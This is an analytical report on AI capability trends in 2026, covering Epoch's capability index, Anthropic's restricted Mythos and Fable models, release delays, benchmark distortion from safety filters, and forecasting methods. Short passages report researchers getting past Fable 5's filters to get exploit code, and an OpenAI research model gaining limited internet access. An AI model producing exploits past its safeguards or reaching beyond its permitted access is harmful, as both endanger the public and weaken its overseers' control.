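The top figure is not a believable long-term rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that it comes from a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. The line after the break therefore measures little more than a single jump of about eight points. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained another 20 points by late July. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5, released that month, at 162.1, roughly one point above Mythos Preview.

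Claude Opus 5 was still above the pre-Mythos trend, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had been on it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was on the newer trend that began with Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. So the jump has lasted, but these scores alone don't show how steep the new trend is. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, which includes Anthropic's unreleased models, is the better evidence for a lasting change.

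Anthropic did not credit AI with the jump. It interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they said earlier models had not helped significantly. The company gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish it, so the public can't check this account. Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified.

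Anthropic's productivity figures help explain how AI could be very useful to researchers without having a clear effect on release dates. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic thinks this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

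These estimates imply a rough size for the effect. If the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to some power $\varepsilon$, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace, then:

$$40^{\varepsilon} = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \varepsilon \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

A fourfold productivity gain would therefore speed up progress by about 30%. If developers kept the steps between records the same size, the average gap would fall from 53 days to about 41. Gaps between reasoning records have ranged from 16 to 104 days, so detecting that change reliably would take several years of records. The 30% figure is uncertain because it depends on people's estimates of their own productivity and on Anthropic's unpublished estimate of how much productivity affects progress.

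In July, Anthropic reported that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, but had not doubled the overall pace of progress for any sustained period. AI's share of the work has continued to grow. According to Sullivan, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development from August and took part in more than 90%. These figures measure how much the company uses AI, not how much time it saves.

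### Whether the faster pace will last

Part of the gain from reasoning models may have been a one-off. Ord found that the initial reasoning training improved answers at a fixed length of reasoning, but that most of the improvement came from models becoming able to benefit from longer reasoning. In one example, the trained model could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. Developers can extend reasoning further, but doing so makes every answer slower and more expensive.

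Developers also can't keep increasing the compute for reasoning training as fast as they did when it was a tiny share of the total. Josh You of Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth in this compute would slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute in general, and that progress would slow as a result. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* put the slowdown within a year.

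The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026. GPT-5's release falls near the middle of the reasoning series, and the frontier rose by 14.8 points per year before it and 14.9 after. Moving the dividing line by one record, to GPT-5 Pro, changes these rates to 12.8 and 18.2, so the data don't rule out a moderate change in either direction. A forecaster who expected compute to grow more slowly could still have been right, since better methods may have made up for it.

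Claude Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, after 84 days. That was the longest lead since o1's, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown, because o1's lead was longer and the next lasted only 16 days before o3 took the record.

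## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: when a release date is not a capability date

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Ordinary customers first got a model of that class 105 days later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

A developer's internal frontier is the best model it has, released or not. Trend charts show only the public frontier, so they can mislead forecasters if the gap between the two is changing.

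### From internal use to public release

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | 105 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models and Anthropic suspends them | 108 |
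| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 122 |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls | 126 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |

Early signs of Mythos Preview's ability worried Anthropic, so for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, later testing showed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Attackers could use the same skills, so Anthropic limited the model to defensive security work.

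Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so outside use began even before 7 April.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Another company with the same model might have released it in April, or not announced it at all.

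Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of one newer model. Fable 5, which is open to everyone, has more filters for dangerous subjects than Mythos 5, which is for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes extensive use by staff before release, and the company reviewed a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. But the card doesn't give the date when staff began using the model, so outsiders don't know whether they had it for weeks or months.

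### The government's order

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

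Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

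The government still had some reason for concern, because one successful bypass doesn't show how much else the same method might unlock. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, but on that evidence a worldwide withdrawal looks out of proportion to the flaw.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

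Dating Fable 5 to its return on 1 July instead of June slightly lowers the growth of record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since o1-mini, from 14.9 points a year to 14.4. The June date is better for charting capability, because outsiders had used the model before the interruption. For studying when businesses could rely on the model, the July date is better.

### Testing a restricted model

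METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, yet Epoch's general index has no score for it. A score requires enough published results, and a few testers with early access may not produce them. Researchers without access can't run the missing tests or check the results Anthropic reports.

Mythos 5 also had no independent evaluations available at launch, as *Behold Mythos!* noted. METR had done a quick assessment for Anthropic, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

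### Testing a model that sometimes isn't the one answering

Anyone could test Fable 5, but some answers came from a weaker model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests for dangerous ones. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The API blocks flagged requests unless the customer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure describes ordinary use and could be far too low for a particular benchmark, because the first version of the filters caught most requests about biology and chemistry.

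Let $f$ be the share of a test's questions that the filters flag. On those questions, let $a$ be the underlying model's success rate and $b$ the weaker model's. The filters then lower the total score by:

$$f(a-b)\ \text{with fallback}, \qquad f\,a\ \text{if blocked requests count as failures}$$

Suppose the filters flag 40% of the questions on a science test, and the underlying model would get 90% of those questions right and Opus 4.8 would get 80%. Fable 5 would lose four points if it falls back to Opus 4.8 for the flagged questions, but 36 points if they go unanswered, enough to make one of the best models in the world look mediocre.

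*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, tested with fallback, scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index. If Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions in Fable 5's place, the underlying model's lead was probably larger.

The distortion is greatest in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because of the filters. A chart of public models would therefore show almost no progress in Anthropic's hacking capabilities that day. The chart would be accurate about what an ordinary customer could do, but it would badly understate what someone who stole the weights could do.

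Tests of whether AI can speed up AI research have the same problem. Fable 5's filters also cover work on frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines, so a test of those skills may measure Opus 4.8 instead.

The filters also keep changing. Anthropic changed how the AI-development filter worked two days after launch, added the new cybersecurity filter before 1 July, and later loosened the biology filters. Two people who tested "Fable 5" a month apart could therefore get different scores from the same weights. A published score needs a date and a note on how the tester handled flagged requests.

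Tables that mix the two models' scores make this harder to follow. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the cybersecurity scores in the Fable column are those of its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives both models' scores on a test of scientific research, and they differ by less than a point, so Fable 5.2's filters may matter very little on many benchmarks.

### Anthropic's own capability index

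Anthropic does have general scores for its restricted models. They are on its in-house version of the ECI, which also showed the 1.86-fold to 4.3-fold speed-up leading up to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic uses Epoch's equation and much of Epoch's data, but its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. It fits the equation to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Only a few tests and models connect the private results to the public ones, so an error in the results for those few could move all of Anthropic's models up or down together relative to everyone else's.

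The mix of tests also affects which skills count most, and Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Few of its tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

Mixing the two scales can mislead. Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3, and Epoch scores Fable 5 at 162.5, so a reader who compared them directly would conclude that adding filters made the model more capable. Anthropic's scores also change between editions, as Epoch's do. Mythos Preview gained about two points between the June and July reports, although the model had not changed.

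Differences within one edition are more useful. In June, Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview. Their announcements were 63 days apart, which gives a rate of 13.8 points a year, close to Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that the Mythos jump raised its trend line without making it steeper.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily (156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5). The rate also depends on release dates. Mythos 5 must have been in internal use by 9 June, at most 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. The central scores therefore imply a rate of at least eight points a year between first internal uses. If staff got Mythos 5 well before June, that rate could be much higher than 14 points a year.

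The same 2.4 points give a rough estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over public models. If a point is about the same size on both indexes, Mythos Preview would score about 160 on Epoch's. The public record on 24 February was GPT-5.3 Codex's 156.2, and no public model passed 160 until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. That puts Anthropic's staff up to two months ahead of the public in general capability. The early version they first used may have been weaker than the final one, which would shorten the lead. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 Pro before releasing it, so Anthropic was not necessarily ahead of OpenAI.

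By this estimate, a public Mythos Preview would have held the ECI record for only 16 days. Leaving it out probably does little to distort the general trend, though it matters a great deal for cybersecurity.

### How a changing delay bends the trend

A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate. If every company releases its models exactly three months after finishing them, the public trend line is the internal line moved three months to the right. The two slopes differ only while the delay is getting longer or shorter.

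Suppose internal capability grows at a steady rate $s$, and the best public model at time $t$ is $D_0 + d\,t$ months old. The number $d$ says how many months the delay grows each month. Public capability is then whatever the internal frontier was that many months ago:

$$P(t) = I\big(t - D_0 - d\,t\big) = I(0) + s\big[(1-d)\,t - D_0\big]$$

If internal capability grows at a rate $s$ and the delay before release lengthens at a rate $d$, the capability of released models grows at $s(1-d)$. If the delay rises from two months to five over a year, $d$ is 3/12, or 0.25, and internal growth of 14 points a year appears as 10.5 points a year in released models.

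| Delay at start and end of the year | $d$ | Public growth, points a year | Internal lead at end of year, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months, then 2 | −0.25 | 17.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 months, then 1 | −0.08 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 months throughout | 0 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 months, then 3 | 0.08 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 months, then 5 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 5.8 |

The first row shows that a company that keeps shortening its release delay can seem to be making progress 25% faster while its research continues at the old pace. This can't last, because the delay can't fall below zero. A lengthening delay can hide a real acceleration for longer. With $d$ at 0.25, internal growth could rise from 14 to almost 19 points a year while public growth stayed at 14.

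Forecasters also need to specify which delay they mean. The formula uses the age of the best public model on a given day. If the delay is instead the time from finishing a model to releasing it, and it rises from two to five months for models finished a year apart, their releases are 15 months apart. The 14-point gain is then spread over those 15 months, so public growth is 14 × 12/15, or 11.2 points a year.

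### What lengthens the delay and what shortens it

A pause in training differs from a delay in release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

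The pause slowed the internal frontier, but by far too little to see in the ECI. Even if all progress had stopped for those 11 days, the loss at 14 points a year would be 0.4 points. Some research probably continued, so the true loss was probably smaller.

The reviews, especially the one before release, are more likely to widen the gap between internal and public models. But a new review that always takes a month widens the gap only once, by about 1.2 points, and then public growth returns to its old rate. Reviews would have to keep getting longer to keep the public trend flatter. That could happen if stronger models need more testing, but a company can also get faster at a review it has done several times.

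Government testing could have a similar effect. After the June order, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, for testing before broad release. If the agencies test alongside Anthropic's own testers, this may add no time. An order like June's is harder to forecast because it can come after release and without warning. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

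Competition gives companies a reason to release models sooner, because a company that waits can lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad biology filters so that it could release Fable 5 as soon as possible. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores within a point of Fable 5, less than seven weeks before the launch, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI's release made Anthropic hurry.

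Withholding a model also protects the public less once competitors sell something similar. Anthropic made essentially this point in its complaint about the Amazon report, and for the same reason, a long restricted release becomes harder to justify over time.

Releasing one model in two forms lets a company sell most of the model's abilities early and keep the most dangerous ones for approved users. The delay before public release then differs by subject, so forecasters need a separate release date for each. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access, so a single capability could reach partners, verified specialists and the public at three different times.

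### Evidence that would reveal the internal frontier

The most useful disclosure, and one of the simplest, would be the date staff first used each major model and its score at that time on a fixed set of tests. Forecasters could then plot the scores against both the internal dates and the release dates and compare the slopes. The tests need to stay the same because scores from a refitted index can move by as much as two months of progress. A company could publish all this after release, when it would give competitors little help.

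Disclosures after release leave out unreleased models, but companies can describe these in regular risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month. Its August report referred to two internal models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Outside reviewers with access to private data can check more. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its February report and shared a draft of an internal review. The February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as private tests of AI research skills. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from that evidence, but readers have to trust both organisations' accounts of it.

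METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up, while Anthropic's own figure is 1.7. Together these figures give a first, very rough estimate of $d$. If the larger figure describes the internal trend and the smaller one the public trend, then $1-d$ is 1.7/1.9 and $d$ is about 0.1. The delay would then be growing by a little over a month a year. But METR's interval is wide enough to allow anything from a shrinking delay to one growing by almost five months a year.

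Repeating the assessment every six months with the same tests would narrow that range. Anthropic could also narrow it by publishing the date it first used Fable 5's underlying model internally, which would reveal nothing about how it trained the model.

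## Epoch's September 2026 projection and the models released that autumn

In September 2026, Epoch AI extended its trend line for reasoning models to the end of the year. The line projected a score of about 168 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a record set in early November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by mid-November the best score on the index was 173. Part of the difference comes from changes to the index, which raised most older scores too. After correcting for those changes, the new record is still further above the line than any record Epoch had used to draw it, but it is inside the projection's 90% interval.

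### How Epoch built the projection

The line is a least-squares fit to the scores of 13 record-setting releases, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rises by 0.27 points a week.

The interval has to allow for two kinds of error: the scores are uncertain, and records would not fall exactly on a line even if every score were right. For the first, Epoch AI used the 500 resampled sets of benchmark results behind the ECI's own intervals. It fitted a separate line to each set, with an intercept $a_d$, a slope $b_d$ and a residual standard deviation $s_d$, which measures how far records typically fall from that line. For the second, it spread the next record around each line using Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails that suits small samples. Averaging the 500 distributions gives the probability that a record set on date $t$ scores below $x$:

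$$F(x \mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{x - a_d - b_d\,t}{s_d}\right)$$

Here $F_{\nu_d}$ is the cumulative t distribution with $\nu_d$ degrees of freedom, and $\nu_d$ depends on the number of records. The interval runs from the score where this probability is 5% to the score where it is 95%. Epoch gives weekly values, and the row for 9 November is an interpolation between two of them.

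| Date | Trend line | 90% interval for a new record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| 1 October 2026 | 166.4 | 163.0–172.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |
| 19 November 2026 | 168.3 | 164.7–174.4 |
| 31 December 2026 | 169.9 | 166.2–176.3 |

The interval applies only to models that set a record, so a small, cheap model can score 20 points lower without counting against the projection. A long wait between records doesn't count against it either. If no company had set a record all autumn, the frontier would have ended the year more than seven points below the projected line, but there would have been no new record to test the interval. A forecaster who cares about the pace of progress should therefore also pick a date in advance and compare the record on that date with the line.

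Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the scores. An ordinary 90% prediction interval based on the 13 central scores alone would run from 165.4 to 170.4 on 9 November, about half the width of Epoch's. Epoch's interval also extends further above the line than below it, probably because o1-mini's true score could be further below its central estimate than above it, and a lower starting point makes the line steeper.

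Epoch's formula leaves out the error in the slope. Thirteen points can't determine a slope exactly, even if all the scores are correct, and the error grows as the line extends further. By November, including it would widen the spread around each of the 500 lines by about a fifth.

### Scoring the autumn's records

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the date of Epoch's data. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that the model set a record on the ECI. This was an easy test for the lower end of the interval, because Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5 and the lower limit did not reach that level until 17 September, so any record before then had to be above the limit.

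OpenAI said it built Astra with its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That fits Epoch's 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The trend line doesn't account for compute, so anyone who expected a much larger run had a reason to forecast a score above the line.

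Claude Opus 5.5's reported score of 167 is inside the projection's interval for every date from Astra's launch to the end of the year. But the score tests the projection only if it beat the record when the model was released.

The best test of the projection is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. Globaia, which runs a public AI tracker based partly on Epoch's data, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, while Epoch's own model pages list the best score on the index as 173. Rounding or a slightly different edition of the data could explain the difference, but it matters because the projection's upper limit for that day is 173.9, which is below Globaia's figure and above Epoch's.

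Neither figure can be compared directly with the projection, because Epoch refitted the index during the autumn and switched to a Bayesian model in November. The table compares the September scores with those on four of Epoch's model pages from mid-November (*Claude Opus 4.5*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.8*), which also list some competing models.

| Model | September | Mid-November | Change |
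|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 156 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 156 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 157 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 160 | +2.3 |

The changes average a rise of 1.2 points, though each could be off by up to half a point because the November pages round to whole numbers. Scores had also changed over the summer. The Decoder reported that Epoch first scored Claude Opus 5, released in late July, at 159, when Fable 5 was at 161. By 1 September, Opus 5 was at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5.

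If Fable 5.2's score includes the average rise, it would be about 171.8 on the September scale, or 3.9 points above the line. The gap would be about five points with the smallest change in the table and about three with the largest. The 13 earlier records were less than a point from the line on average, and none was more than 2.2 points away. An interval based only on their central scores would have excluded Fable 5.2, so Epoch was right to allow for uncertainty in the scores.

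Those 3.9 points equal a little over three months of progress at the line's pace. The forecast was respectable, since assuming no progress after Fable 5 would have been off by more than nine points.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the other model at the top of the index by mid-November. At most one of the two can have been first to reach the new level, and a model that came second without setting a record would not count as another success for the projection. Even two records would be weaker evidence than they seem, because an error in the index at this level would probably affect both.

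Globaia's tracker counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, while the September data contain nine. This suggests three more in the autumn, although refitting could have changed the earlier count. The tracker's starting point may be less reliable, because it puts the March 2023 GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126.2 in the September data. Refitting may have lowered the score, or the tracker may have used the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9 in the September data. Combining the tracker's first and last figures with September's scores for the years between would give the wrong growth rate at both ends.

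### When the measures disagreed

GPT-6 Astra looked like a large advance on some tests and almost no advance on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9.

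The published Tier 4 percentages are consistent with a test of 41 problems, on which Astra missed one and Sol missed about seven. Astra's gain is real, but it leaves later models almost no room to improve on this test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% on the same version of the test, and Epoch's pages show a best score of 100% by mid-November 2026.

Astra's tie with Sol on the Intelligence Index lasted six days. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as putting Astra level with Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Astra's score had meanwhile fallen from 61 to 53, which means the index had changed. Sol's had fallen by about 14 points, so the new version of the index must have given more weight to the kinds of work where Astra was better. Artificial Analysis's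 page on Astra gives a third score, 57.

An index could miss a large improvement on one component test if the model did worse on another. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, 19 points above Sol. But it did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took 24 turns on a typical GDPval task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra may have been stopping too early on work that rewards thoroughness.

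Astra also cost much less than Fable 5.1, the model it tied with, at $3.26 per task on its highest setting compared with $7.63. Record scores don't reflect this gain.

Benchmark scores can depend as much on the test set-up as on the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. MindStudio points out that Astra scored only 62.7% through the benchmark's standard interface. OpenAI got the higher score after changing two settings, and it says the changes better reflect real use and do not specifically target this test. Even 62.7% would be a large advance on Sol's published score, but only the 99.9% result suggests that the test has little room left to measure progress.

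The models released later in the autumn also ranked differently from test to test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these results:

| Test | Anthropic's 5.2 model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2, programming | 69.9% (Fable) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 51.4% (Fable) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
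| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, scientific research | 74.6% (Mythos) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

OpenAI's launch page gives Astra 64.6% on the same science test, compared with the newspaper's 68.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is fractionally ahead of Astra on OpenAI's figure but more than three points behind on the newspaper's. Differences between test set-ups can therefore change which model ranks second, but not which ranks first.

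High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. The ECI may still rank models correctly, but it has no score at which a model becomes good enough to replace someone.

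### Google's four releases in seven weeks

Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, and the size of the improvement varied widely from one to the next. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Neon followed three weeks later, with what the firm called a small gain over Carbon and a cost per task about 17% lower.

Judging by the scores, the first of these Google releases was a large advance in capability, while the second was a small step and mainly a saving. A forecaster who saw only the dates would count the two equally and probably conclude that Google's progress had been steady, or even speeding up. The nine points can't be added to a chart of ECI scores, because the two indexes use different scales.

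The comparison also mixes two kinds of access, because only selected users could use Google's Carbon when it took first place on the Intelligence Index. Most customers may have received some of Carbon's improvement at the same time as Neon's.

### METR's time horizon reaches its ceiling

METR found with its revised task collection that the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubled about every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The frontier's 14 ECI points a year imply a doubling every 130 days at Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling. The match is partly luck, because neither figure is that precise.

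The old collection of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days over the same period. The revision made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising GPT-5's. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The starting date affects the estimate even more, since models released since 2024 give a doubling time of only 89 days.

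By April 2026, according to Globaia, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, just above the 16 hours beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Only 31 of the collection's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on how it does on these few long ones and on whether their estimated times are right. The same problem had appeared earlier with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 320 minutes had an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

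Extending the trend from 17 hours shows how little METR's tasks could reveal about the autumn's models. By the day Fable 5.2 came out, 216 days after Globaia's April figure, the horizon would be:

| Assumed doubling time | Projected horizon, hours |
|---|---|
| 161 days, the slow end of METR's interval | 43 |
| 131 days, METR's estimate since 2023 | 53 |
| 107 days, the fast end of the interval | 69 |
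| 89 days, METR's estimate since 2024 | 91 |

All four are far above the limit, so METR can't distinguish between them with its current tasks. It would need many tasks that take people a week or two, and timing experts on those is slow and expensive.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic provides a different check, based on benchmark scores instead of task lengths. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025, and have gained about 29 a year since. Including other developers' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR considers the 1.4 figure more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

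A 1.4-fold speed-up would mean about 21 points a year. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record on Epoch's index rose at about 22 points a year after correcting for the refit. Measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April instead, the rate is about 18. These rates are consistent with a moderate acceleration that a straight line through older records would miss. But they are weak evidence, because an error of three points in Fable 5.2's score would change the 22-point rate by seven points a year.

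### Forecasting the dates themselves

Public guesses about when a named model will arrive have sometimes been badly wrong. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but it came out 21 months later. In spring 2026, OpenAI was rumoured to be launching GPT-6 on 14 April, and even some people who doubted the exact day thought April or May was very likely. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 142 days after the rumoured date.

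These two misses are an unfair sample of rumours, because people remember the ones that failed. But the second shows a common problem with forecasting a product name. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, nine days after the rumoured date. If the rumour was about that model, it was nearly right about the timing and wrong only about the name.

Forecasting the next record avoids the naming problem, and past gaps give a starting point. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the ECI record for 84 days. Only two of the 12 earlier gaps between reasoning records had lasted that long, and both ended within another three weeks. That makes a new record in September look almost certain. But if records came at random, once every 53 days on average, the chance of one in the next 30 days would be:

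$$1 - e^{-30/53} \approx 43\%$$

Under that assumption, a long wait doesn't make the next record any more likely. But companies plan their releases, so a sensible forecast was probably between the two estimates, perhaps 60%. Astra arrived two days later, which slightly favours the higher estimate, but a single result can't show which method is better.

A forecaster also has to know what will count as a release. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised wider access "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the first users as businesses, which would have time to fix security weaknesses before others got the model. Five reasonable questions about that day have different answers:

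| Question about GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had OpenAI announced it? | Yes |
| Could any outside organisation use it? | Yes |
| Could all paying ChatGPT subscribers use it? | No |
| Could any developer use it through the API? | No |
| Could anyone download the weights? | No |

A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that OpenAI would "release GPT-6 by 3 September" could score well or badly depending on how the rules defined "release". Adding "to the public" helps only a little, because someone still has to decide whether a release to paying subscribers counts. OpenAI's launch plan did not mention free users.

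The same ambiguity affects questions about which company leads. On 28 October, Google had the top model on the Intelligence Index only if a release to selected users counted. For Claude Mythos Preview, the date differs by two months depending on whether the restricted or the public release counts.

Questions about scores need to specify an edition of the data as well as a date. Suppose someone had asked whether any Claude Opus model released by the end of May 2026 would score at least 159 on the ECI. The best of these models, Opus 4.8, scored below 159 in the September data but at least 159 on the November page, so the answer depends on the edition even though the model had not changed.

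Small differences in timing matter much less for a trend line than for a yes-or-no question. Moving Astra's date back by a week would change the score the line implies by less than 0.3 points, but it could make a correct yes-or-no answer wrong.
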